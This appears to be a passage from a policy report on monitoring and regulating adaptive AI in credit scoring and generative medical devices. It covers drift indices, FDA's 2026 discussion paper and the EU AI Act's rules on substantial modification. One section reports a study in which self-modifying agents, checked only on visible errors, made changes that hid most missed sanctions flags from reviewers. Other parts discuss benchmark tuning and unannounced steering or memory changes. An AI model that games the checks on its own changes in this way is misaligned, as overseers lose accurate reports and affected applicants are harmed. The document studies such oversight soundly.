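PSI = Σ(aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

The bank sorts applicants into bands, for example by how much of their income goes on debt. The expected share of applicants in band i is eᵢ, usually taken from the data used to build the model, and aᵢ is the actual share now. No term can be negative, because aᵢ − eᵢ and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another.

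Suppose the bank expected 30% of applicants in the low-debt band, 40% in the middle and 30% in the high-debt band, but the actual shares are 20%, 40% and 40%:

PSI = (−0.1) × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0 + 0.1 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.041 + 0 + 0.029 ≈ 0.07

Banks usually treat values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major shift, so this result would not trigger an alert. The shift could still matter. If 2% of borrowers default in the low band, 5% in the middle and 10% in the high band, the expected default rate has risen from 5.6% to 6.4%, or 80 more defaults for every 10,000 loans.

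The usual levels are also the same for every sample size. With ten bands and only 100 new applicants, the index would average about 0.09 by chance even if the population had not changed. With 10,000 applicants it would average about 0.0009, so an index of 0.07 would be strong evidence of a real shift. A bank should set the alarm level according to the number of cases and the cost of missing a change.

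The index above depends only on the mix of applicants, so even with more data it can't detect a change in the component that turns applicants' data into default estimates. Suppose the mix stays exactly as expected and the bank lends to anyone whose estimated probability of default is 6% or less. The table compares the original component with two faulty recalibrations and includes a second index, calculated from the estimates instead of the applicants' data.

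| What the component does | Index on inputs | Index on estimates | Default rate on approved loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates 2%, 5% and 10% correctly | 0 | 0 | 3.7% |
| Halves every estimate | 0 | Above 0.25 | 5.6% |
| Reverses the order of the bands | 0 | 0 | 7.1% |

If the component halves every estimate, the bank lends to all the applicants, including those in the riskiest band. The index on the estimates gives a clear alarm, but the input index stays at zero. If a coding error reverses the order of the bands, the bank refuses its safest applicants and lends to its riskiest. Both indices stay at zero, because 30% of applicants still get an estimate of 2%, 40% get 5% and 30% get 10%, even though the safest and riskiest applicants have swapped estimates.

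The bank could catch both errors on the first day by running a fixed set of past applications through each new version and comparing the estimates one by one. If the bands were reversed, 60% of the estimates would change. The bank can't tell from this comparison which version is right, because a correct response to a recession would also change many estimates. It needs repayment data to find out, although missed payments in the first two or three months can give it an early indication.

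### Agents that edit their own instructions

The choice of what to monitor matters even more if software uses the results to modify itself. Akhtyamov (2026) studied this problem in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* for credit pipelines, in which several language-model agents query registries, screen applicants and draft lending decisions. Such a pipeline has to change when a supervisor reinterprets a rule, and the software could propose the change itself.

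Akhtyamov would let an adaptive AI system change only the harness: the instructions, the logic for using tools, and the choice and arrangement of small units that a bank can test separately. The language model's weights would stay fixed. A bank can compare two harnesses line by line, test the difference and restore the old version, but a reviewer can't examine a change to the weights as a set of separate edits.

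Each proposed harness faces a test on past cases before it goes into use. Let r be the number of errors it puts right, w the number of new errors it makes, and n the number of cases where that kind of error is possible. The net improvement is:

g = (r − w)/n

The software admits the change only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for g is above zero and the new harness gets wrong no more than 0.5% of the cases that the old one got right. It logs every decision before deployment and links each record to the previous one, so that removing or reordering an entry is detectable.

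In one run, the software proposed that formal designations, such as being on a sanctions list, should no longer be grounds for flagging someone. Among 4,561 cases that should have been cleared, this removed 287 false alarms and added 4, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points (interval 5.5 to 6.9). But the change failed because the new harness would have got wrong 864 (12.9%) of the 6,696 cases that the old one had got right.

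Akhtyamov tested the method on simulated screening alerts. The original rule flagged anyone whose name matched a list and who held at least 25% of a company. Partway through each run, the rule became narrower in one of three ways. It raised the threshold, dropped some kinds of match, or counted the effective stake through a chain of companies. Under the third change, someone with 60% of a firm that owned 40% of another would count as holding 24% of the second firm. Each change made the old harness flag too many people.

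Simulated analysts reviewed every flagged case but audited only 5% of cleared cases, so they saw all the false alarms and very few of the misses. For comparison, Akhtyamov replaced the admission test with a simpler check that accepted any change reducing the visible errors in recent cases.

| Results over 90 runs | Full admission test | Visible errors only |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
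| Changes admitted | 144 | 550 |
| Admitted changes that increased errors on separate cases | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with more than 10% of flags missed | 0 | 49 |

In one group of runs, after the rule dropped several kinds of match, the simpler check reduced false alarms from an average of 36.9% to 2.0%, as low as the correct harness achieved. It also led the software to miss an average of 79.7% of the people it should have flagged. A manager who looked only at reviewed alerts would not have seen those misses and would have thought the problem was almost completely fixed.

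The comparison is good evidence that a self-modifying system needs a test on fully labelled cases. The zero in the table is weaker evidence, as Akhtyamov acknowledges, because the separate cases came from the same simulated data as the test cases, so a change that passed on one half would nearly always pass on the other. The simulation also contained no language model. A fixed rule with 2% random errors stood in for the agent, and a random search proposed changes from a short list that included the right one. A language model that wrote new instructions freely could fail in ways this experiment did not cover.

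When the past cases kept their old labels, the test rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly the correct harness, because the old rule counted a correct repair as a mistake. A person therefore has to write the new rule in executable form and use it to relabel the cases. If that person gets the rule wrong, the software will adapt to the wrong rule.

In the hardest version of the ownership problem, the 0.5% limit also made the software miss the repair in 5 of 10 runs, because random errors pushed the correct harness over the limit. Doubling the limit to 1% let the software find the repair in all ten runs without accepting a harmful change.

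The bank would in effect be writing its own predetermined change control plan, and Akhtyamov designed the method partly to fit the EU AI Act's exception for planned changes. But a supplier could still replace the language model while the harness stayed the same. To guard against this, a bank would have to insist on a fixed model version where it can, and regularly run a set of standard prompts to see whether the answers have changed.

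### Harm that monitoring finds too late

Even good monitoring detects many errors only after they have caused harm. Suppose a bank uses the component that reversed the bands. The bank makes 1,000 loans of $10,000 a month and loses half of each loan that defaults. The default rate rises by 3.4 percentage points, so each month's lending eventually costs the bank an extra $170,000. If the bank notices the error only after it has a year of repayment data, its avoidable losses will be about $2 million.

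Defenders of monitoring reply that a bank can cap its exposure and reverse many of its decisions. The expected extra loss is:

loans per month × share given to the new version × months until detection × extra default rate × loss per default

If the bank gives the new version only 10% of applications, the loss over a year falls to about $200,000. If it also reruns past applications and finds the error within a month, the loss falls to about $17,000. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept similar reasoning in SR 26-2. They suggest limiting a model's use or monitoring it more closely when a bank urgently needs to use it before validating it.

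The cap also slows the collection of evidence. With 100 loans in the first month, the bank would expect about four defaults from a sound model and seven from the faulty one, too small a difference to tell the two apart reliably. After a year and 1,200 loans, it would expect about 45 and 86 defaults, a difference that would be hard to miss. The bank therefore needs the rerun of past applications as well as the cap.

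The reply is convincing for the bank's own money, since a bank can plan for a limited loss and absorb it, but it is weaker for applicants. A bank can restore a credit limit or refund an overcharge, but it may not be able to help someone who lost a house because it wrongly refused them a mortgage. The cap reduces the number of people harmed in this way, but it doesn't reduce the harm to each of them. If many banks buy the same model, their separate caps also won't prevent them from all making the same mistake at once.

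Monitoring also offers less protection when a system can do harm quickly. The results of a lending model's decisions emerge over months, but an agent that sends payments could empty an account before anyone reads a monitoring report. A bank can make such an agent safer by blocking any transfer above a fixed amount, which is the kind of limit that runtime assurance enforces. Aviation authorities have even less reason to rely on finding errors afterwards, because a crash can't be reversed, even if an airline restricts a new flight controller to a tenth of its flights.

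## Testing a generative medical device the way clinicians are tested

The maker of a generative medical device can't check its output as simply as a bank can check a credit model, by eventually seeing whether each borrower repays or defaults. If someone describes chest pain to a chatbot over ten messages, many replies would be acceptable and a few could be fatal. The maker also can't list the possible conversations in advance, the way engineers can list speeds and altitudes for an autopilot.

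Medical boards likewise can't test a doctor on every patient, so they examine a sample of what the doctor knows and can do, and hospitals supervise the doctor's early practice. Supporters of the fifth view would assess generative devices similarly, by testing what the finished product can do and then monitoring it in use.

### FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

FDA described this approach on 18 August 2026 in a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy. According to the web page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, it also does not convey what evidence FDA will expect in future submissions. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that FDA looked to clinicians as a model because these devices accept too many possible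 inputs to test them all.

Formal guidance may take years, as it did after FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI. During that wait, FDA made policy through individual decisions and authorized the first predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

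Makers of generative devices have almost no FDA decisions to guide them. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorized a generative device. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, identifies one in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026): UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. The spokesperson and Innolitics may define "generative" differently. According to Innolitics, UpDoc has a conversational layer around a deterministic protocol, and clinicians supervise it. This design is closer to runtime assurance than to an AI doctor.

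### Two axes of risk

FDA would grade each function of a device on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are offering information only (such as a cardiovascular risk score), directing the user to do something, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second is how severe the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

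Programs with the same degree of autonomy can carry different levels of risk. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low and advice on adjusting basal insulin ranks high, though both only provide information. Among programs that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

FDA would judge how directive a function is by the substance of its answers, so a maker couldn't lower the grade by adding "talk to your doctor" to each one. Functions for patients may rank higher on the severity scale because patients usually can't check the output. A function can also become more directive within a few minutes, as a conversation moves from general information to instructions, so FDA would assess realistic conversations from start to finish.

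It would also count both missed emergencies and needless referrals. If 50 of 1,000 people who ask a chatbot about chest pain need emergency care, a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital misses no emergencies but sends 950 people there needlessly. It would still get a perfect score if its maker measured only missed emergencies.

Covington points out that FDA does not explain which functions are medical devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing classes I to III. The last gap matters because the grid and the classes can rank the same device differently. Control-IQ, the insulin pump program, would rank near the top of the grid's scales for both independence and severity, because it acts on its own and a wrong dose can be fatal. Yet FDA put it in class II because the agency could examine its rule and set controls for its hazards.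 The grid leaves out how predictable a device's behaviour is, which is where a generative device differs most from a pump.

### Benchmarks and clinical confirmation

Before sale, the maker would first run many tests without patients, which FDA calls device benchmarking. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups, and the maker would choose among them based on the device's use and risk.

| Group | What the tests would probe |
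|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies; staying within scope when users try to manipulate the device; admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Current medical knowledge; gathering information; calculating doses; communicating clearly |
| Generalizability | Reliability across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations; performance across demographic groups and dialects |
| Agentic conduct | Planning within limits, noticing when a tool fails, and stopping for a person's approval before an irreversible step |

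A device would fail some of these tests for refusing questions within its scope, as well as for answering questions outside it. Sounding confident about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure.

The device maker would set its methods and acceptance criteria beforehand. FDA would require whoever marks the answers, whether people or another language model, to be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model. Innolitics favours using a model because it is cheap. Clinicians could annotate 1,000 reports, and a model checked against their work could mark the next 9,000. But an independently owned model could still make the same errors as the device. If both learned an outdated dosing rule from the same websites, the marker would accept the wrong dose. Clinicians would need to keep checking a random sample of its marks, including answers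 that it passed.

Clinical confirmation, the next stage, would test the device in more realistic conditions. FDA lists five methods in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients. For a chatbot that advises people on insulin, they might work like this:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the chatbot on questions that patients have already asked.
2. In a shadow deployment, the chatbot answers live questions, but neither patients nor their nurses see the answers.
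3. Trained actors play patients and talk to it.
4. Clinicians judge how it handled real cases.
5. In a prospective study, patients use it and researchers follow their health, sometimes in a randomized trial.

FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. That makes sense for a tool that explains a diagnosis, but it is harder to justify for the insulin chatbot. The first two methods can't show whether patients misunderstand the advice, and tests with actors can't measure its effect on blood glucose. Only a prospective study measures what happens to people who follow the advice.

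### The configured device and its updates

The test would apply to "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", not to the foundation model alone. A model rarely reaches patients by itself. A typical product combines it with instructions (the prompt), a search tool that retrieves medical documents, filters that block some outputs (guardrails), and orchestration software that decides which step comes next. If the maker replaces the document library, the chatbot may recommend a different dose even if the model's weights stay the same. A steering component and its gate are also part of the configured device, so a maker that added them after testing the model would have to test the combination.

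Test results from before the device is sold would serve as a baseline. After a change, the maker would rerun the same benchmarks on the device and compare the results. FDA mentions a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) as one way to arrange this. It also asks which changes a maker could handle within its own quality system, without involving the agency.

A PCCP has to list specific modifications in advance, so it probably can't cover these changes well. The maker of a chatbot may rewrite its prompt every week in response to complaints. The maker could instead ask FDA to allow any prompt change that passes the benchmarks. Innolitics describes a PCCP this way, as a means of having tests approved in advance. But FDA would then be approving tests rather than a list of changes, and the maker could alter anything the tests did not cover. That might be acceptable for a prompt that sets the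 tone of a reply, but FDA would have good reason to insist on seeing changes to a prompt that tells the chatbot when to call an ambulance.

Updates by the model's supplier are harder still, because the device maker may not know about them. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists such updates among the ways a device can change after sale. FDA has asked for ideas on contracts and technical controls that would help makers detect and respond to them. Innolitics recommends a fixed model version and regular reruns of a standard test, much the same precautions a bank would need, as well as advance notice of updates. Running the test every night, as Innolitics has proposed, would catch a large change by the next morning, but not a rare new error that the test questions miss.

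FDA has also suggested a voluntary master file for foundation models. A supplier would give FDA confidential information about its model, and with the supplier's permission, device makers could refer to the file without seeing it. The file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and its results for different groups of patients. It could also include any commitment to announce updates. MedTech Dive reported a comparison with master files for drug capsules, which let a drug maker use a supplier's capsule without learning how the supplier makes it.

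The comparison is limited because a capsule does much the same thing in every drug, whereas a model's behaviour depends on the prompt and tools around it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". The commitment on updates would probably help device makers most, since they could retest before a new version arrived. It would be much less useful if the supplier could withdraw the old version the day after announcing an update.

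### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

Under one idea in the paper, FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely after sale. The maker could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift. FDA asks whether software agents could do part of this work. MedTech Dive reports that makers would be responsible for the monitoring, with possible roles for clinicians, institutions and payers.

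Since 2024, Innolitics has argued for accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards. Monitoring covers the version people are using and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, whereas a study before sale covers one version and one group of patients, months before launch. Monitoring also costs less before the maker has any revenue, which matters to small companies and to Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients are small companies.

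The argument is sound for common errors but weaker for rare, serious ones. A device that has 100,000 conversations a month and gives a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000 will give about ten dangerous answers a month. Clinicians who review a random 1,000 conversations each month will find one about every ten months, by which time roughly 100 patients will have received one. The maker could focus the reviews on conversations that the device treated as urgent, but the worst failures may be in urgent conversations that it treated as routine. Injury reports from patients and hospitals would help, provided that someone connects the injury to the conversation.

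Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that FDA's device centre has been reluctant to make this kind of trade in the past. But the agency has begun to try something similar with digital health devices in general. Under the TEMPO pilot, announced in December 2025, FDA may choose not to enforce certain requirements, including authorization before sale, against selected makers that collect and report data on how their devices perform. The devices must be for patients treated under a related Medicare payment programme, ACCESS, for conditions such as diabetes, chronic pain and depression.

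The pilot lets a selected maker offer a product to a defined group of patients while the maker gathers evidence for a later submission. It does not authorize any device and isn't specific to generative AI. For a generative device, this is more cautious than general sale, because the number of patients is limited and FDA has agreed beforehand what data it will receive. But it still exposes those patients to a device that the agency has not found to be safe and effective.

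### What the comments ask for

The FDA took comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The commenters disagree widely.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes in principle, but argues that neither makers nor reviewers could place a device on them consistently. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, and for fewer sudden jumps in what FDA requires. Its best argument is that if a slight difference in wording moves a product into a category with far heavier requirements, makers will design products to stay just inside the lighter category instead of reducing the risk. Requirements that rise gradually would remove much of that incentive.

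The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It wants makers to show how well a device performs particular tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. The two approaches overlap, since most of FDA's ten elements are tasks and the maker would choose them based on the device's intended use. But the Chamber is right about the word, because a patient who hears that a chatbot passed a competency examination may trust it with questions the examination didn't cover.

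The Chamber thinks FDA should consider whether a qualified person reviews the output of a patient tool before anyone acts on it, and should not assume a higher risk merely because the user is a patient. That approach is reasonable for a tool that prepares questions for a doctor's appointment, but it doesn't help the case for a tool that tells someone at home to change tonight's insulin dose, because nobody else will see the advice in time.

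Clinicians' groups are most concerned about responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that they want FDA to hold makers accountable for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that makers are best placed to evaluate the tools. A doctor sees one answer at a time and can't run thousands of test conversations or find out that a supplier replaced the model overnight. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight.

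Hospitals control some things that makers do not, such as which staff use a device and for which patients, so they can't pass all of the responsibility to makers. But their ability to monitor devices varies widely. 24x7 reported that the American Hospital Association, in comments on an earlier FDA request, asked the agency to concentrate on higher-risk devices and warned that rural and safety-net hospitals lack resources. If FDA accepts less evidence before sale because it expects hospitals to monitor devices in use, and these hospitals can't, their patients will have less protection than patients elsewhere.

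*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients commented too. They have the most at stake in the proposed trade because they would use the device while its risks were least certain. Some might gladly accept that if, for instance, the alternative were a three-month wait for a specialist, but they could make that choice only if the maker told them how much was still unknown.

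FDA's paper draws on academic research, citing several proposals for assessing medical AI as if it were a clinician, including one by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel for a form of licence. Other research gives reasons to be careful with clinician-style examinations.

### Whether examinations predict a machine's failures

Examinations work for doctors partly because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can explain how kidney disease affects a drug dose will almost certainly notice that a patient's weight recorded as 700 kilograms is a typing error. Examiners can safely infer the second ability from the first, so they don't test it. They can't make the same inference about a language model, which may answer the hard question well and then fail because the patient gave the same facts in a different order.

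FDA's ten elements address part of this objection. They include repeated runs, rewordings, changes in the order of information, implausible values and attempts at manipulation, none of which a medical board would use to test a doctor. These tests cover known weaknesses of language models. A new model may have others, so the examination would need regular revision.

Benchmarks can also become less useful as developers learn to pass them. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) warns that developers may fit a model to a particular test at the expense of its performance elsewhere. A foundation model's training data may also already contain the questions in a public benchmark. FDA recognizes this danger, as well as the risk that a benchmark becomes too easy or does not represent real patients.

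Re-benchmarking makes the problem worse, because each reuse of the same questions gives the maker another chance to tune the device to them. FDA is also considering shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare products but give every maker a reason to study the same test. Medical boards keep their questions confidential and replace them regularly. An independent body could do the same for devices, reusing some old questions for comparison and adding new ones to detect tuning.

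Even a good benchmark measures a device only under test conditions. In 2025, Medical Device Network reported, FDA noted that static benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing, real-world environments. Clinical confirmation is meant to test that behaviour, and the comparison with doctors supports requiring it. No country lets a medical student practise alone after only a written exam. People trust the licence in large part because of the years of supervised work that follow the exam, and the corresponding stage for a device would have to be more than a few weeks of shadow deployment.

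### Where the pass mark comes from

FDA wants makers to set their acceptance criteria before testing, but Lenz objects that the paper does not explain where those criteria should come from. A maker that must announce its criteria in advance can't loosen them after seeing the results, but it can still choose lenient ones. For example, the plan for Fibresolve, a lung-scan program, allowed a 10-point loss of sensitivity.

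When a question has no single correct answer, FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. DHInsights raises doubts about using an average clinician as the standard. Half of all clinicians do better than the median, so replacing a good doctor with a median-level device would make a patient's care worse, even though the same device would help a patient who has no doctor.

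A doctor who is wrong about a drug puts only their own patients at risk, and colleagues with other training may notice the mistake. A device repeats its mistake to every patient who asks, in every hospital that uses it. Even if two thousand doctors and one device had the same average error rate, the device's errors would be far more concentrated in particular kinds of patient. FDA should therefore set limits on specific dangerous errors, such as failing to recognize a heart attack, as well as on the average score. Its severity scale could help rank which errors need the strictest limits, but someone still has to decide how many missed heart attacks are tolerable, and the agency has so far left that question to public comment.

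### FDA's legal authority

FDA says the paper does not address whether existing law allows the approaches it describes. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. U.S. states license doctors, and FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. Some members of FDA's advisory committee raised the same issue in 2024, asking whether the agency should be involved at all, according to RAPS.

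FDA answers that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". I find this convincing as far as testing goes, because software intended to diagnose or treat disease is generally a device unless Congress has excluded it, and the agency already demands clinical data for such software. Calling the tests a competency assessment doesn't make them a medical licence. The industry association AdvaMed took a similar view of FDA's powers in comments on an earlier request, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency's review pathways updated, as RAPS reported in January 2025.

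Accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for more afterward has less certain legal support. For a high-risk device, the law requires reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness before approval. It also requires FDA to consider whether controls after sale can reduce the effectiveness data needed for approval. That provision would help a maker that could show its insulin chatbot rarely gives dangerous advice but was less sure how much it improves patients' glucose control. Because the provision does not mention safety, a maker that did not yet know how often the advice was dangerous could not rely on it.

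## When does behaviour that varies at runtime count as a change to the product?

A maker who must retest a chatbot after every change needs to know what counts as a change. If regulators define the term too narrowly, people will rely on products that nobody has assessed, but too broad a definition will force makers to resubmit unaltered products. The EU AI Act has an explicit rule on this, which applies to both credit scoring and medical devices.

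### The rule in the EU AI Act

The Act's heaviest requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include most AI medical devices and software that scores people's creditworthiness. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must complete a conformity assessment before sale to show that the system meets them.

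Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if two things are true:

- the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment;
- the change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

The provider then needs a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4). *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) points out that EU lawmakers used a similar definition for cybersecurity in the Cyber Resilience Act.

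Article 43(4) also covers systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

Suppose the credit model that recalibrates every month raises one applicant's estimated probability of default from 4% to 6%. If the provider documented that updates could move estimates by up to three percentage points, and tested the model across that range, the rise is part of the assessed product. If the estimate later reaches 9%, the documentation no longer covers the change, and the provider has to check whether the update has affected compliance, for instance with the accuracy requirement. An estimate of 9% might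 be correct in a severe recession, so leaving the documented range does not automatically make a modification substantial.

Providers therefore have a reason to foresee as much as possible. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice, because it determines how much reassessment will follow and who will have to do it. A statement that "the system may adapt to its users" should not be enough for Article 43(4), because it covers almost any change and nobody can assess the effects of a change described so vaguely.

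The two industries also differ in who carries out the new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The provider of a credit-scoring system both decides whether a change is substantial and does the assessment itself, so it avoids that work if it decides the change isn't substantial. Most makers of AI medical devices need a notified body for the assessment. CERRE notes that under the Blue Guide, the European Commission's guide to EU product rules, companies in either industry don't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect.

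### Two tests for medical devices

Medical device makers already had to follow rules on product changes. Under the EU Medical Device Regulation, for example, the maker of a class III (highest-risk) device needs its notified body's approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use.

In June 2025 the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its AI Board published non-binding joint guidance on how the device rules and the AI Act fit together (European Commission, *MDCG 2025-6*, 2025). One notified body can check both sets of requirements in a single assessment. But OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*, a commentary on the guidance, explains that a "substantial modification" under the AI Act does not automatically match a significant change under device law, so the manufacturer has to check each change against both definitions.

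A modification can count as a change under the AI Act but not under medical device law, or vice versa. A maker that stops its software from logging certain events may breach the AI Act's logging requirement while leaving the device as safe as before. A new adhesive on a glucose sensor might irritate the skin and need approval under device law without affecting the AI. A retrained model that misses more tumours would probably count as a change under both laws.

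The guidance also repeats the exception for planned changes, but makers still lack detailed advice on which changes count as substantial. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the Commission has to write guidelines on substantial modification, and that someone will then have to work out how they apply to devices. In June 2026, CERRE described the guidelines as still forthcoming.

### When the duties apply

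The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk requirements in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The requirements now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk medical devices from 2 August 2028.

Lawmakers took machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope but kept medical devices in it. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that it can limit particular requirements of the Act. It cannot limit Article 43 this way, so device makers will still have to apply the Act's test for a change. But if the Commission removes a requirement for some devices, changes to those devices can no longer affect compliance with it.

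Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". A maker that has sold one unit of a model before then can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design stays the same. This gives makers a reason to postpone improvements. They must also interpret what counts as a significant design change. An assistant designed to store memories presumably does not change its design each time it stores one.

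### Four tests and three cases

Article 3(23) does not define "a change to an AI system". There are at least four ways to test for one:

- altered parameters: someone, or some software, has changed the stored numbers or code that determine how the system works;
- persistent effect: something that happened in one session still affects responses in later ones;
- behaviour outside the assessed range: the system does things that the assessment did not cover;
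- altered intended use: the system now serves a different purpose, or different users or conditions.

The first two tests correspond to separate dimensions in the taxonomy by Afdideh and colleagues.

Three cases illustrate the question. In the first, a chatbot that advises patients on insulin has a fixed gate, which steers the model towards caution when a message seems to describe an emergency. In the second, a bank's lending assistant stores notes between sessions, including corrections from loan officers, and reads them before answering later questions. In the third, the insulin chatbot's provider tells no one that it has replaced the steering vector, the set of numbers that the gate adds to the model's activations.

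| Test | Fixed gate | Stored memories | Replaced vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered parameters | No | No | Not in the base model, but yes in the steering component |
| Persistent effect | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside the assessed range | Only if the assessment missed something | Depends on the notes | Unknown until someone tests it |
| Altered intended use | No | Usually not | Usually not |

For the fixed gate, the tests give different results only if the original assessment had a gap. Suppose the gate mistakes Spanish messages about sports injuries for emergencies, and nobody tested such messages. The chatbot's behaviour is outside the assessed range, but nothing has changed since the assessment. The provider has discovered a fault in the original product and should correct it. A regulator who called the fault a modification would be treating a gap in the original assessment as a later change.

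Checking only a system's parameters can be misleading, because stored memories can also change its behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent had its instructions edited and then accumulated 50 memories. Researchers restored the original instructions but kept the memories, and the agent's responses remained nearly as far from the original ones as they had been before the restoration. This was a preliminary run, and the memories may simply have introduced new topics. Still, the result suggests that a bank could restore every approved file without getting the approved behaviour back.

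Memories could also change what the assistant is for. Suppose a bank buys it to summarize loan applications, and loan officers' notes gradually lead it to rank the applicants. It would then be helping to assess creditworthiness, a high-risk use that nobody decided to deploy it for. CERRE warns that the Act's rule on changing a system's purpose fits such cases badly. If the assistant was not high-risk when the bank bought it, there would also be no conformity assessment to compare its new behaviour with.

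Whether replacing the vector counts as a change to the product depends on what counts as a parameter. It makes more sense to include the vector than to look only at the base model's weights, which stay the same. Aviation authorities similarly treat a configuration file as part of the approved software. CERRE suggests that guidance should cover changes to the model, the surrounding system, safeguards and human oversight. Replacing a vector that makes a medical chatbot more cautious would then count as a change to a safeguard, regardless of which file contains the vector.

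But an altered file does not necessarily matter. If the provider rebuilds the vector from the same examples and the numbers differ only in the sixth decimal place, the chatbot will probably behave as before. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a much larger effect, in which a fine-tuning update cut the rate at which a model recommended urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. If a new steering vector had the same effect on the insulin chatbot, patients could die even though the label still described its intended use accurately. Article 3(23) sets no numerical threshold, so even a fall this large would be evidence for a legal decision but would not determine it.

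The chatbot's provider may also not know about the replacement if it buys the steered model from another company. CERRE finds that the Act contains little on how companies in a supply chain should notify one another of changes. Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance, and the Digital Omnibus added fines for breaching this duty. A provider can use that agreement to require notice before the supplier replaces anything.

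Sometimes a system's behaviour changes without anyone modifying it. In a CERRE example, one hospital system estimates the risks of surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider makes a planned update that improves its estimates for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives a different mix of risk scores from the one its maker used for validation, so it may miss patients it would previously have caught. The alarm system's parameters, memory and intended use have not changed, so only the test of assessed behaviour can reveal the problem.

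The tests work best together. An altered file, a new stored memory or a change in a connected system gives the provider a reason to check whether a new assessment is necessary, and the assessed range and the intended use help it decide. Article 3(23) has a similar structure, provided that "change" covers more than the model's weights.

### Why compute is a poor measure of change

The Commission has used a numerical threshold for the related question of when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on the duties of a model provider. Its guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Afdideh and colleagues cite Hacker and Holweg's objection that this threshold may miss techniques that need little computation, such as activation steering and knowledge editing.

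A rough calculation shows how cheap steering can be. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and took 10²⁵ operations to train, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Engineers can make a steering vector by running example prompts through the model and comparing its activations. Reading one token, a word or part of a word, takes about two operations per parameter. For 2,000 prompts of 200 tokens each, the total is:

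2 × 10¹¹ × 2,000 × 200 = 8 × 10¹⁶ operations

That is about 40 million times below the threshold, yet the resulting vector could affect every answer. Conversely, a company might use a lot of compute to retrain a model on nearly identical data and hardly change its behaviour.

The objection is persuasive, but it does not show a gap in Article 3(23), which contains no compute threshold, so a provider can make a substantial modification by changing a single line of code. Regulators or companies could still mistakenly apply the one-third figure to high-risk systems because it is easier to calculate than an effect on patients or borrowers.

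### Keeping versions of a system's memory

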